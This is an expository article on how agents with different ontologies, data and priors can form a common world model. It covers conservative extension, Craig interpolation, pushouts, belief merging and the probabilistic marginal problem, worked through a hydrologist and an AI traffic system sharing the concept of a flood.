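# Building a common world model between agents with different ontologies and data

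## What is a common world model, and what could keep two agents from having one?

A common world model is a single representation of some part of the world that two or more agents can use to predict what will happen and to plan what to do. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a government department, a robot or a computer program. Agents rarely start with a common model, because each has learned its own from its own experience and in its own concepts. Logicians, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all studied whether such separate models can be combined into one.

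### World models and their parts

Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea back to him and adds that AI researchers have not agreed on what a world model fundamentally is. In the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the core of a world model is predicting an environment's next state from its current state and an action. The Shanghai team stresses that an agent usually sees only part of the state, so it also needs beliefs about the rest and a way to update them. Broadly defined, a world model is an agent's representation of what exists, how it changes and how likely each outcome is. The agent, which can be a person or a neural network, uses it to predict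 and plan.

Suppose one agent, Ana, is a hydrologist who reasons about rain and floods on one river, and another, Ben, is an AI traffic system that reasons about floods and bridge closures in the town downstream. Ana's model doesn't include bridges and Ben's doesn't include rain, so neither agent alone can work out how likely a bridge is to close after a night of heavy rain upstream. Both models include floods, so together the agents seem to have enough information to work it out.

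An agent's ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which it states its world model, together with the relations it assumes among them. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. In computer science, Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, describes an ontology as something people design for a purpose, typically a set of classes, attributes and relationships for modeling some domain. Ana's might contain rain, soil moisture, river level and flood, plus the assumption that rain raises the river. If Ben is a neural network that formed its internal variables in training, nobody may ever have written its ontology down. Two hydrologists can share an ontology and still expect different floods, because an ontology by itself contains no forecast.

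An agent's observables are the variables it can measure directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define observables separately for each agent and each decision. Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so it can only guess at sunshine from the readings that sunshine affects. A latent variable is one that an agent infers to explain its observables, though another agent may observe it. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. For Ana, the reading of a rain gauge is observable and the wetness of the soil upstream is latent. Ben works from traffic cameras and closure logs and observes neither.

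An agent's data are the values it has recorded for its observables. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking in those data, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for updating the prior, which is to assign probability zero to every possibility the data rule out, then scale up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. If Ana thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another before the data came in, she still thinks so afterwards, so her conclusions depend on her prior as well as her data.

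### Four ways for two models to differ

In the easiest case, Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "flood", have recorded the same floods, and started from the same prior probabilities. Real pairs of agents may use different words for the same thing, or have different concepts, data or priors.

Using different words for the same thing is the mildest problem, but it can still cause errors. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, describes a physical sensor with three identifiers, TT-4201, %IW64 and ReflowZone4, in three separate hierarchies. An agent that lacks the link between them treats the sensor as three independent streams of data, and could then mistake one reading for three pieces of evidence. Ana and Ben would have the same problem if Ana's records listed the river gauge by station code and Ben's listed it by asset number. The solution is a correspondence,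 which is a claim that a term in one ontology is equal to, narrower than or broader than a term in the other.

When the concepts themselves differ, there may be no true correspondence between them. Hydrologists, for example, use "flood" in more than one way. The National Weather Service's *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019), a US manual, separates "bankfull stage", the height above which a river overflows its lowest natural bank, from "flood stage", the height at which rising water begins to affect lives, property or commerce. It notes under both headings that the two are not necessarily the same. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *flooding* also covers surface runoff that collects in low-lying areas, which need not involve a river. Suppose Ana uses "flood" to mean water over the banks, and Ben uses it to mean water that stops traffic. A river spilling onto an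 empty meadow is then a flood only for Ana, and a cloudburst filling the underpass by the bridge is a flood only for Ben. The two concepts overlap only partly, so neither is equal to, narrower than or broader than the other.

A shared word can hide such a gap for a long time. In *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, Rovai (2026) linked the Information Exchange Standard, an ontology for exchanging information across the UK government, to several ontologies of buildings. The standard and one of these ontologies, Brick, had different concepts of a floor. Treating the two concepts as a match caused no visible problems while Rovai merged the ontologies two at a time. The error appeared only when Rovai added a third building ontology to the merger, because its rules about which classes can share members made it impossible for five of Brick's classes to have any members.

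Concepts can also differ in their level of detail. *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches* (Visser, Jones and colleagues, 1997) compared two ontologies of student records. Cardiff's had one term for students who had passed the year, while Liverpool's distinguished those who passed from those whom the university deemed to have passed, for instance because they had been ill. Translating from Liverpool's terms to Cardiff's is easy but loses this distinction. Translating back is much harder, because Cardiff's term doesn't show which kind of pass a student got. Translation is harder still when two ontologies classify the same things by different criteria, as when one sorts animals into mammals and birds and the other into carnivores and herbivores. Both sides can use "animal" instead, but that may be too vague to be useful.

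Two agents may lack a common world model because they have different data. Ana has rain and river records, while Ben has camera footage and closure logs. Even if they shared an ontology and a prior, they would hold different posteriors. Sharing their records would help only if the recipient could interpret them. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator and drone receive the same measurements, but the operator can't interpret the laser points, and the drone's system may have far better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it.

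Two agents can share all their data, understand it fully, and still disagree because they started with different priors. Suppose Ana and Ben look at the same run of wet winters. Ana's prior favours a lasting shift in the climate, so she raises her probability of a wet winter next year, while Ben's favours alternating wet and dry spells, so he lowers his. Both have followed the rule for updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with ravens. Seeing a hundred black ones raises the probability that the next will be black under some coherent priors but not under others. Philosophers disagree about whether a prior has to be more than coherent. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which usually means spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to.

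Fixing one of these mismatches does not necessarily fix the others. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Early earth-centred and sun-centred models gave similar predictions of where the planets would appear, so their users could agree on nearly every observation while picturing quite different universes. Sharing data did not resolve the disagreement either. Everyone could see that the stars appear the same size all year, and both sides took this as confirmation of their model. Geocentrists reasoned that the earth sits still at an equal distance from the stars, and heliocentrists that the stars are too far away for the earth's motion to visibly change their size.

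Fixing one mismatch between Ana and Ben can make another worse. Suppose they settle the vocabulary first and do it carelessly, declaring that Ana's "flood" means the same as Ben's. When they then pool their records, wet meadows and blocked underpasses will count as the same event, and both agents will learn from corrupted data. The mismatches also tend to have a common origin. Oktar and colleagues note that team members who see very different data, perhaps because each works on a different part of the task, may come to represent the task differently, which makes it harder for them to communicate.

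### When an agent can accept a joint model

Suppose someone offers Ana a joint model that covers rain, floods and bridge closures. A natural test of whether she can accept it is whether it extends her own model. *A joint model extends an agent's own if it leaves unchanged everything the agent already claims in its own terms.* Ana's terms are rain and floods, so the joint model can include anything about bridges, but it can't remove or add claims about rain and floods alone, or change her probability of a flood after heavy rain. Ben applies the same test to floods and closures, and the model is acceptable to both only if it passes both tests. In logic, the exact version of this test is called conservative extension. In probability, the test is that the joint model's marginal over each agent's variables, meaning the distribution it gives to those variables alone, must match the agent's own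 distribution.

Ana has practical reasons to insist on it. Her warning thresholds, her old reports and her colleagues' habits all depend on what "flood" means in her model, and an extension lets her keep them without checking Ben's part. People who maintain large vocabularies have the same concern. The survey *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (2018) gives the example of someone who adds fifty concept names to SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 300,000, and needs to know that the meaning of unrelated terms has not changed.

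Checking a merged ontology for contradictions is not enough to ensure that two agents share a world model. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) merged the Information Exchange Standard with HQDM, the data model beneath Britain's National Digital Twin, by treating thirteen correspondences from an expert's list as strict equalities. The result contained no contradictions, which is all that most people check. But it implied 218 subclass relations between the Information Exchange Standard's own classes that the standard does not assert, such as that every investigation is a state. It also left a hundred classes, including "witness", unable to have any members.

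The test is too strict, though, when an agent is wrong. If silt has been distorting Ana's river gauge for years, her model may rule out floods that Ben has on camera. Any joint model that gets those floods right must contradict hers, so it fails the test. HQDM is a real example. Rovai found that 39 of its 229 classes, including "employment" and "ownership", could have no members even before the merger. A merger that keeps every consequence of HQDM must keep those classes empty too. Rovai counted only the classes that a merger newly emptied, which is a sensible way to compare mergers but doesn't fix the original fault.

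A joint model can also fail the test when the other agent brings honest evidence. Ben's footage should change Ana's probabilities, so a joint model that uses her revised probabilities will fail when tested against her old model. It is better for Ana to correct her model and take in whatever evidence she accepts, then apply the test using the updated model. Any remaining change comes from how the two models were joined, and she has good reason to refuse it. Ontology specialists have separate names for these operations. In Ontology Matching's glossary, *Terminology*, "merging" leaves the initial ontologies unaltered, while "reconciliation" typically requires changes to one or both.

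### Four outcomes

A joint model is the most that Ana and Ben can hope for. It lets them answer questions that span both ontologies, such as how likely a closure is given heavy rain, or how a new upstream reservoir would affect traffic. People often call building such a model "model merging", but the phrase has two unrelated meanings. In logic and statistics, it means joining two theories or probability distributions into one that covers both. In machine learning, it usually means combining the weights of two neural networks (the numbers they learned in training), for example by averaging them. The averaged network is not guaranteed to preserve either original's predictions, so it may fail the test of acceptance completely.

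With a translation, the two models stay separate and the agents convert terms as they need them. Ana can send a warning that Ben can use, and neither has to adopt the other's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study the case where two agents make identical predictions about some observables but explain them with different latent variables, and ask when one agent's latents are a function of the other's. Stuckenschmidt and Timm, in *Adapting Communication Vocabularies using Shared Ontologies*, describe a trade-off between merging ontologies and mapping between them. Merging reduces the agents' autonomy, since all of them then depend on one global ontology. Mapping preserves autonomy but takes so much manual work that it is worthwhile only for ontologies that agents often use together. They also show how agents can use a partial translation. If an agent wants to ask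 about farm animals but its partner lacks the concept, it can ask about cows and pigs instead, and will get correct but incomplete answers.

Even with a translation, the agents have nowhere to record a fact that belongs to neither model. Ana can pass on her probability of a flood and Ben can turn it into a probability of closure, but this chain assumes that rain affects the bridge only through floods. If heavy rain also closes the bridge by reducing visibility, the chain gives the wrong answer. Neither agent can notice the error, because Ana has no concept of closure and Ben has no concept of rain.

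The agents may settle for agreeing only on particular predictions, such as the probability that water will cover the bridge by morning. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem and the protocols that grew out of it concern this kind of agreement. Ana and Ben can then staff the roadblocks together without discussing soil moisture. But like the geocentrist and the heliocentrist, they may agree on everything they have compared and still disagree on a new question, such as what would happen if engineers raised the river wall.

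Finally, they may agree only on a plan. Ana wants the bridge shut tonight because she expects the river to peak. Ben's model gives no special weight to the river, but Ben also wants it shut because the deck needs repairs and a closure at night would cause little disruption. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how courts and lawyers routinely agree on the result in a case, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle.

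A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai alignment as a translation problem*, argues that more is necessary. It says that two agents who are to control a system together must each see the plan as beneficial by their own model, and infers that they can then find a shared model which both regard as a generalisation of their own. This inference seems hasty, because Ana and Ben can each approve of closing the bridge tonight using only their own model. The argument is stronger for plans that agents must keep revising, as in the post, which imagines them alternating between deliberation and action. If the forecast peak moves to noon, Ana will want to move the closure and Ben will not, and their agreement about tonight gives them no common basis for deciding. A joint model would let them work out what each choice leads to, but it would not settle how much a delayed commuter matters compared with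 a risk of drowning, so even two agents with a perfect common model can fail to agree on a plan.

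## When can two logical theories be joined without changing either?

In logic, an agent's theory is the set of sentences it holds to be true, and its vocabulary is the set of non-logical terms in those sentences, such as "flood" and "heavy rain". The terms "and", "not", "every", "some" and "is identical to" belong to the logic, so every agent has them. A theory entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible situation where the theory is true. Ana is therefore committed to far more than she has written down. The simplest way to join two theories is to take their union, which contains every sentence in either theory.

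The union is a conservative extension of Ana's theory if it entails nothing in Ana's vocabulary that her theory didn't already entail. Like Rovai's merged ontology, the union can fail this test without containing a contradiction. Suppose Ana's theory is that every night of heavy rain brings a flood, and Ben's is that every flood closes the bridge and that the bridge never closes in summer. Both agents have a term for summer. All three sentences could be true together, so the union is consistent. But together they entail that heavy rain never falls on a summer night. That sentence uses only Ana's terms, and her theory didn't entail it, so accepting Ben's claims about the bridge would commit her to a new claim about the climate.

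Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed running this test whenever someone extends or merges ontologies. If the test fails, they want the software to produce a "witness", a description that something could satisfy before the change but not after it. In one of their examples, a developer adds the rule that a certain kind of web service takes a user ID as input, and that a user ID is neither an integer nor an array. The witness is a service of that kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays. The developer may or may not have meant to rule that out. Ana's witness is a summer night with heavy rain, which she surely didn't mean to rule out.

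### Why the shared vocabulary settles it

Ben's theory affected Ana's only through the terms they share. This is true in general for first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. *The union of two first-order theories is a conservative extension of both exactly when the two theories entail the same sentences in their shared vocabulary.*

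The proof depends on a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. Whenever one first-order sentence entails another, there is a third sentence, called an interpolant, that is entailed by the first, entails the second, and uses only terms that occur in both. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example. "There is a cat, and every cat is big and green" entails "something big is a cat or a dog". The two sentences share the terms "cat" and "big", and one interpolant is "there is a big cat".

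One direction of the result has a short proof. Suppose the union of Ana's theory A and Ben's theory B is conservative over both, and A entails a sentence in their shared vocabulary. The union then entails that sentence, and since the sentence is also in B's vocabulary, conservativity means B entails it too. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

For the other direction, suppose A and B have the same shared consequences, and their union entails a sentence *s* in Ana's vocabulary. We must show that A alone entails *s*.

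1. A proof of *s* is finite, so it uses finitely many sentences. Let *a* be the conjunction of those from A and *b* the conjunction of those from B. Together, *a* and *b* entail *s*.
2. So *b* alone entails "if *a*, then *s*". Here *b* is in Ben's vocabulary and the conditional is in Ana's.
3. By Craig's theorem there is an interpolant *i* in the shared vocabulary, such that *b* entails *i*, and *i* entails "if *a*, then *s*".
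4. B entails *i*. Since A and B have the same shared consequences, A entails *i* too.
5. A also entails *a*, and *i* and *a* together give *s*. So A entails *s*.

In the bridge example, *s* is "heavy rain never falls in summer" and *i* is "there are no summer floods". The proof breaks at step 4 because B entails *i* and A doesn't. The interpolant *i* is the sentence Ana and Ben need to discuss. If Ana thinks it is false, she must reject at least one of Ben's two claims.

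If Ana has no objection to the claim about floods, the repair is simple. Each agent adds to its own theory everything the other's theory entails in the shared vocabulary. As long as the two sets of consequences don't contradict each other, both agents then have the same shared consequences, and the union is a conservative extension of both updated theories. Ana still ends up believing that summer nights have no heavy rain, but now because she has accepted a claim about floods that she could examine first.

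Abraham Robinson's closely related joint consistency theorem states that the union of two first-order theories is inconsistent only if one theory entails a sentence in their shared vocabulary and the other entails its negation. Ten Cate and Comer derive it from Craig's theorem much as above, with a contradiction in place of *s*. They take it to mean that two knowledge bases "can be safely combined" if they don't contradict each other on statements in their common vocabulary. "Safely" is too strong if the agents want to keep their own models, because Ana's and Ben's theories pass Robinson's test but fail the conservativity test.

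Neither theorem holds in every logic. Craig's fails if the agents consider only finite worlds. In ten Cate and Comer's counterexample, one theory sorts everything into pairs, and the other sorts everything into pairs except for one group of three. In a finite world the first requires an even number of things and the second an odd number, so they can't both be true. The only term they share is "is identical to", and no first-order sentence using that alone can express that the number of things is even, so no sentence in their shared vocabulary follows from one theory and contradicts the other.

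Description logics, in which people write most formal ontologies, are also a mixed case. Most are restricted forms of first-order logic that give up some expressive power to make reasoning easier. According to *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, the basic logics EL and ALC have a property called robustness under joins, which amounts to the half of the result that protects one party. The property fails in ALCH, which extends ALC with statements that one relation implies another, such as "is a daughter of" implying "is a child of".

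### Pushouts

The result above assumes that Ana and Ben already share some terms. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, makes this assumption explicit in its account of merging. It starts with Ana's theory, Ben's theory, a small theory of the shared part, and a translation from the shared theory into each of theirs. To build the merged theory, called the pushout, we first treat Ana's terms as different from Ben's, even where the words look the same, and then merge any terms that translate the same shared term. The pushout contains the sentences of both theories, rewritten in the merged vocabulary.

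The pushout is the smallest theory that includes both agents' theories and treats their shared part the same way in each. Any other such theory must also include a translated copy of the pushout. Whoever merges the theories this way therefore can't add opinions of their own. But the pushout may still be inconsistent or fail to be conservative.

The pushout is a conservative extension of Ana's theory if the translations keep different terms different and Ben's theory is a conservative extension of the shared part. Ben's theory then entails nothing about the shared terms that isn't in the shared part, and Ana's theory already contains all of that, so step 4 of the proof holds for her theory. *Logical support for modularisation* studies how pushouts preserve conservative extensions across logical systems and connects this to interpolation. The condition fails in the bridge example because the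 shared part consists of the bare terms "flood" and "summer", and Ben's theory adds that they never go together.

The construction takes the shared part and the two translations as given, but real agents usually lack them. If the shared part contains both of Liverpool's terms for passing the year and the translation maps both to Cardiff's single term, the pushout makes Liverpool's two kinds of pass identical. Rovai's merger through strict equalities was in effect a pushout, and its unwanted subclass relations came from the inputs Rovai gave it.

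A pushout can only merge terms, so it can't express that one term is narrower than another. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* describes a more general test for such cases, which treats the correspondences as a third theory. The union of all three theories must entail nothing in either agent's vocabulary that the agent's own theory didn't already entail. Correspondences produced by real matching systems can violate this requirement.

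### What the agents would have to send each other

To compare their consequences in the shared vocabulary, Ana and Ben need a finite way to write them down. A uniform interpolant of Ana's theory is a finite theory in the shared vocabulary that follows from hers and entails all her consequences in that vocabulary. If each agent can compute one, they can exchange them and check whether the two are equivalent. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung and Knorr, 2025) points out that uniform interpolants are also suited to publishing a knowledge base without disclosing anything about its private terms.

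A finite summary may not exist. First-order logic does not always have uniform interpolants, and Craig, by his own account, found his theorem after failing to prove that it does. Very simple ontologies can lack them too. One of Jung and Knorr's examples, put in everyday words, has two rules: every heir is a person, and every person has a parent who is a person. If the shared terms are "heir" and "parent", the shared consequences are that every heir has a parent, that every heir has a parent who has a parent, and so on forever. Two rules were enough to express this infinite list because they could use the word "person".

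Jung and Knorr report that in both EL and ALC, a finite summary, when one exists, can be triply exponential in the size of the ontology (of the form 2^(2^(2^*n*))). The proof for EL uses an ontology containing a binary counter whose bits are private terms. The summary must list separately every pattern that the counter would have recognised. With a three-bit counter, the ontology has about fifteen rules and the summary has more than 10³⁸.

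These are worst cases. Jung and Knorr describe several programs that compute uniform interpolants, including LETHE and FAME, and write that many such methods produce results even for larger realistic ontologies. When no finite summary exists, the programs can keep a few helper terms or stop at a chosen depth. Ana and Ben should likewise allow a few extra words in their shared vocabulary if those words make the message shorter.

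### The cost of checking

Ana may prefer to have a computer check directly whether a proposed union is conservative. The difficulty of this check depends on the logic. The table compares it with the difficulty of ordinary reasoning, which means deciding whether one concept falls under another or, in the last two rows, whether a sentence can be true.

| Logic | What it can express | Ordinary reasoning | Checking conservativity |
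|---|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "has some" | polynomial time | ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | also "not", "or", "has only" | ExpTime | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQI | also counting, and relations read backwards | ExpTime | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQIO | also names of particular individuals | NExpTime | undecidable |
| Two-variable first-order logic | any first-order sentence with at most two variables | decidable | undecidable |
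| First-order logic | everything above | undecidable | undecidable |

Lutz and Wolter proved the EL result in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, and Ghilardi and colleagues proved the ALC result. Lutz, Walther and Wolter proved the results for ALCQI and ALCQIO in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*. The number of steps needed to solve an ExpTime problem may grow exponentially with the size of the input, and for a 2ExpTime problem the exponent is itself exponential. For an input of size 10, 2^10 is about a thousand, while 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class.

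EL matters most in practice, because the medical terminology SNOMED CT and other very large ontologies use it or mild extensions of it. Checking conservativity in EL is much harder than ordinary reasoning in EL, but Lutz and Wolter observe that it is no harder than ordinary reasoning in ALC, which people consider manageable. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for the common case where an ontology defines each term at most once and without circularity. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter built a tool that lists the differences between two versions of such an ontology, and tested it on versions of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology.

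For ALC, the difficulty of checking depends on whether someone is extending an ontology or merging two. Ghilardi and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the original ontology but doubly exponential in the size of the addition. Checking a few rules added to a large ontology may therefore be feasible. Ana and Ben face a harder case because each one's whole theory is an addition to the other's. The answer may also be hard to use, because the shortest witness to a failure can be triply exponential in length. Protecting only Ana's most important terms doesn't help in the worst case, because the problem then becomes doubly exponential in the size of her own ontology, even if the addition is tiny.

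Checking conservativity is also undecidable in OWL-DL, a standard language for web ontologies, because OWL-DL contains ALCQIO. No program can give the right answer for every pair of OWL-DL ontologies, although one may for many pairs. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*, proved the same for two well-known parts of first-order logic in which ordinary reasoning is decidable. For one of them, the guarded fragment, they showed how to turn any program for a very simple computer into a theory and an addition to it, so that the addition is conservative exactly when the program runs forever. A general method for checking conservativity would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

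Adding a definition of a new term needs no check because it is always conservative. Any situation that fits the old theory will also fit the new one once the new term stands for whatever the definition picks out. Agents can also join their theories without changing either by sharing few terms and agreeing in advance on everything the theories entail about those terms.

The test also depends on which sentences count as Ana's "own terms", and this depends partly on the logic she uses. Lutz and Wolter start with an ontology in which humans eat something, plants grow somewhere, and vegetarian things are healthy. They then add that humans eat food, and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. This extension is conservative in EL but not in ALC, which can express "only" and so gains a new consequence, that humans who eat only plants eat something vegetarian. An agent that moves to a more expressive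 language can therefore discover that a merger it accepted earlier had changed its theory.

New data can expose a change in the same way. Lutz and colleagues consider a stricter test, which requires that in every situation Ana's theory allows, the added terms can be interpreted so that the joint theory holds. If the joint theory passes, it will give the same answers as Ana's theory to questions in her own terms, whatever data she later adds in those terms. The ordinary test doesn't ensure this. The stricter test would be better for agents that go on learning, but it is undecidable even in EL.

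### When the theories contradict each other

If Ana's theory entails a sentence and Ben's entails its negation, no consistent theory can extend both, so any consistent combination must drop part of at least one. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed belief merging, the best-known account of how to choose what to drop. They work in propositional logic, where each agent has beliefs about a finite list of yes-or-no facts, and the result may also have to satisfy certain constraints.

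They proposed a set of postulates for any reasonable merging rule. The result must be consistent whenever the constraints are. If the agents' beliefs are consistent with one another and with the constraints, the result must be all of those beliefs together with the constraints. To be fair between two agents whose beliefs both respect the constraints, the rule can't give a result that is compatible with only one agent's beliefs. If two groups merge their beliefs separately and the two results are compatible, merging everyone's beliefs at once must give the two results combined.

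One family of rules that satisfies the postulates is based on distance. Suppose Ana believes that there was heavy rain and a flood one night, while Ben believes that there was no flood and that the bridge stayed open. For each possible situation, one such rule counts how many facts would have to change to fit Ana's beliefs and how many to fit Ben's, then adds the two numbers. Heavy rain with an open bridge has a total of 1 whether or not there was a flood, because the only mismatch is with one person's belief about the flood. Every other situation has a total of at least 2. The rule keeps the situations with the lowest total, so the merged theory is that there was heavy rain and the bridge stayed open, and it does not settle whether there was a flood. This extends neither original theory, because Ana and Ben each lose their belief about the flood.

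Other rules in the family give stranger compromises. Suppose Ana believes that the river flooded on both Monday and Tuesday, and Ben believes that it flooded on neither. A rule that first minimises the larger of the two distances will conclude that it flooded on exactly one of the two days, since that is one change away from each agent's beliefs. Both agents had ruled this out, so the rule is an odd way to establish facts, though it might be a sensible way to settle competing claims.

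Belief merging also doesn't solve the problem in the first example, where joining the theories ruled out heavy rain in Ana's summers. Those theories were consistent with each other, so the second postulate requires taking their union, which has the unwanted consequence.

Counting facts is also unfair to agents with coarse ontologies. Suppose the agents must respect the constraint that the bridge is closed exactly when there is a flood. Ana reports a flood and Ben reports an open bridge. Overruling either of them means rejecting one fact, so the sum rule doesn't decide between them. Now suppose Ana records the flood under two terms, "high river" and "wet meadow", with a further constraint that these always occur together. Overruling her now means rejecting two facts, while overruling Ben still means rejecting one, so the rule gives the result that there was a flood. The result changed because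 Ana added a term, although she has no more evidence than before.

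## When can two probability models be joined without changing either?

A logical theory separates what is possible from what is not, while a probability model also gives each possibility a probability. Two agents who agree on everything that could happen may therefore still be unable to share a probability model. Ana's model is a distribution over whether there is heavy rain on a given night (R) and whether there is a flood (F), so it gives a probability to each of four combinations. Ben's is a distribution over F and whether a bridge is closed (B). A joint model gives a probability to each of the eight combinations of R, F and B.

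Summing a joint model's probabilities over the variable Ana lacks gives its probabilities for her variables. For example, the probability of rain with a flood is the probability of rain, a flood and a closed bridge plus the probability of rain, a flood and an open bridge. Doing this for all four of her combinations gives the joint model's marginal over R and F, which must equal Ana's distribution if the joint model is to extend hers. Its marginal over F and B must likewise equal Ben's. The marginal problem is to determine whether a joint distribution with the required marginals exists. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) defines it for any number of distributions over overlapping sets of variables.

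### The product construction

If Ana gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.3, no joint model can extend both, because it would give a flood only one probability. The agents could average their numbers, but that would change both models.

Agents who share several variables must agree on the joint distribution of those variables, not just on the distribution of each one. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of a flood on a given night at 0.2 and the probability that the night falls in summer at 0.25. Ana thinks floods are equally likely in all seasons, so her probability of a summer flood is 0.05. Ben thinks summer floods never happen, so his is 0. No joint model can match both probabilities, so the two models can't be joined without changing at least one of them.

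If the agents agree on the whole distribution over their shared variables, a joint model always exists. One way to build it is to multiply:

P(R, F, B) = P_Ana(R, F) × P_Ben(B | F)

The last term is Ben's probability that the bridge is closed or open, given whether there is a flood. Summing over B returns Ana's distribution, because Ben's probabilities for closed and open add up to 1. Summing over R leaves P_Ana(F) × P_Ben(B | F), which is Ben's distribution as long as Ana and Ben give floods the same probability. So, as with first-order theories, the two models can be joined without changing either if and only if they agree about the shared part.

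Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of a flood on a given night at 0.2. Ana thinks the probability of heavy rain is 0.9 if there is a flood and 0.25 if there isn't. Ben thinks the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.8 if there is a flood and 0.05 if there isn't. The probability of heavy rain, a flood and a closed bridge is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, and the probability of heavy rain and a closed bridge without a flood is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01. The total probability of heavy rain and a closed bridge is therefore 0.154. Since the probability of heavy rain is 0.38, the chance that the bridge is closed on a night of heavy rain is 0.154/0.38, or about 41%.

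### How much the two models leave open

The product is one of many joint models that extend both agents' models. We can find the others by looking at nights with and without a flood separately.

Nights with a flood have a total probability of 0.20, which includes 0.18 with rain and 0.16 with a closure. The overlap between rain and closures on these nights is at most 0.16, the smaller of the two, and at least 0.18 + 0.16 − 0.20 = 0.14, because both must fit within 0.20. Nights without a flood have a total probability of 0.80, which includes 0.20 with rain and 0.04 with a closure. These need not overlap, so their overlap can be anything from 0 to 0.04. Adding the two ranges gives a probability between 0.14 and 0.20 that a night has both rain and a closure.

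| | Flood | No flood | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Heavy rain (Ana) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Bridge closed (Ben) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Rain and closed, lowest | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rain and closed, product | 0.144 | 0.01 | 0.154 |
| Rain and closed, highest | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Every value in this range belongs to some joint model that leaves Ana's and Ben's models unchanged, so the chance of a closure on a night of heavy rain could be anything from 37% to 53%. At the top of the range, the bridge never closes on a night without heavy rain. That could happen if drivers' poor visibility in heavy rain, rather than chance, accounts for all the closures that floods don't explain.

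The product rule gives a single value by assuming conditional independence: once we know whether there is a flood, learning whether it rains doesn't change the probabilities for the bridge. Neither agent's model contains this assumption. A common argument for it uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy in bits is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove that when two distributions agree on their shared variables, the product has the highest entropy of all the joint distributions that reproduce both. In the example, the product has about 1.84 bits, while the model at the top of the range has 1.70.

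Ana's model fixes the uncertainty about rain and floods, and Ben's fixes the uncertainty about the bridge for someone who already knows whether there is a flood. On average, also telling that person about the rain either reduces their remaining uncertainty about the bridge or leaves it the same. It stays the same exactly when the rain gives no further information about the bridge, which is what the product rule assumes.

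Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy thus avoids adding any dependence that the two models don't require. This is a reasonable default for an agent who must give a single number, and it will appeal to objective Bayesians, who prefer to spread probability evenly. But Ana has never recorded a closure and Ben has never recorded rain, so all the joint models in the range assign the same probability to Ana's records, and all assign the same probability to Ben's. The records therefore can't favour 0.154 over 0.20, and even a million more nights of separate records would only make the two original models more precise.

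A record of rain and closures on the same nights would help, and the agents may already have one if both dated their records. In 1,000 nights, Ben should have recorded about 40 closures without a flood. If the product rule is right, Ana will have recorded heavy rain on about 10 of those nights. If the probability of closure after heavy rain is at the top of the range, she will have recorded it on all 40. Until they check, it is more honest to report the range, which may be all they need. An ambulance service that changes its routes whenever a closure is more than 30% likely will change them after heavy rain under every joint model, but one with a threshold of 50% can't yet decide. Even a complete record of which events occur together would not settle what would happen if engineers raised the river wall, because that is a causal question.

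### Three or more agents

Cleo dispatches ambulances, and her model covers rain and closures but not floods. She agrees with Ana that heavy rain has a probability of 0.38 and with Ben that closures have a probability of 0.20. From her own records, she puts the probability of both at 0.10. Any two of the three agents can join their models, because they agree on the one variable they share. All three agents cannot join theirs, because Ana's and Ben's models together imply that rain and closures coincide with probability at least 0.14, which is more than Cleo's 0.10.

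*Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (2011) and the 2024 paper on random marginal problems both include a standard, starker example of this problem. Suppose three keepers each watch a different pair of three sluice gates, and each reports that exactly one gate in their pair is open every night. The keepers agree that each individual gate is open on half of all nights. But their reports can't all be true, because three gates that are each either open or closed can't all differ from one another. If the first gate is open, the second must be closed, so the third must be open, but the keeper who watches the first and third reports that they are never both open.

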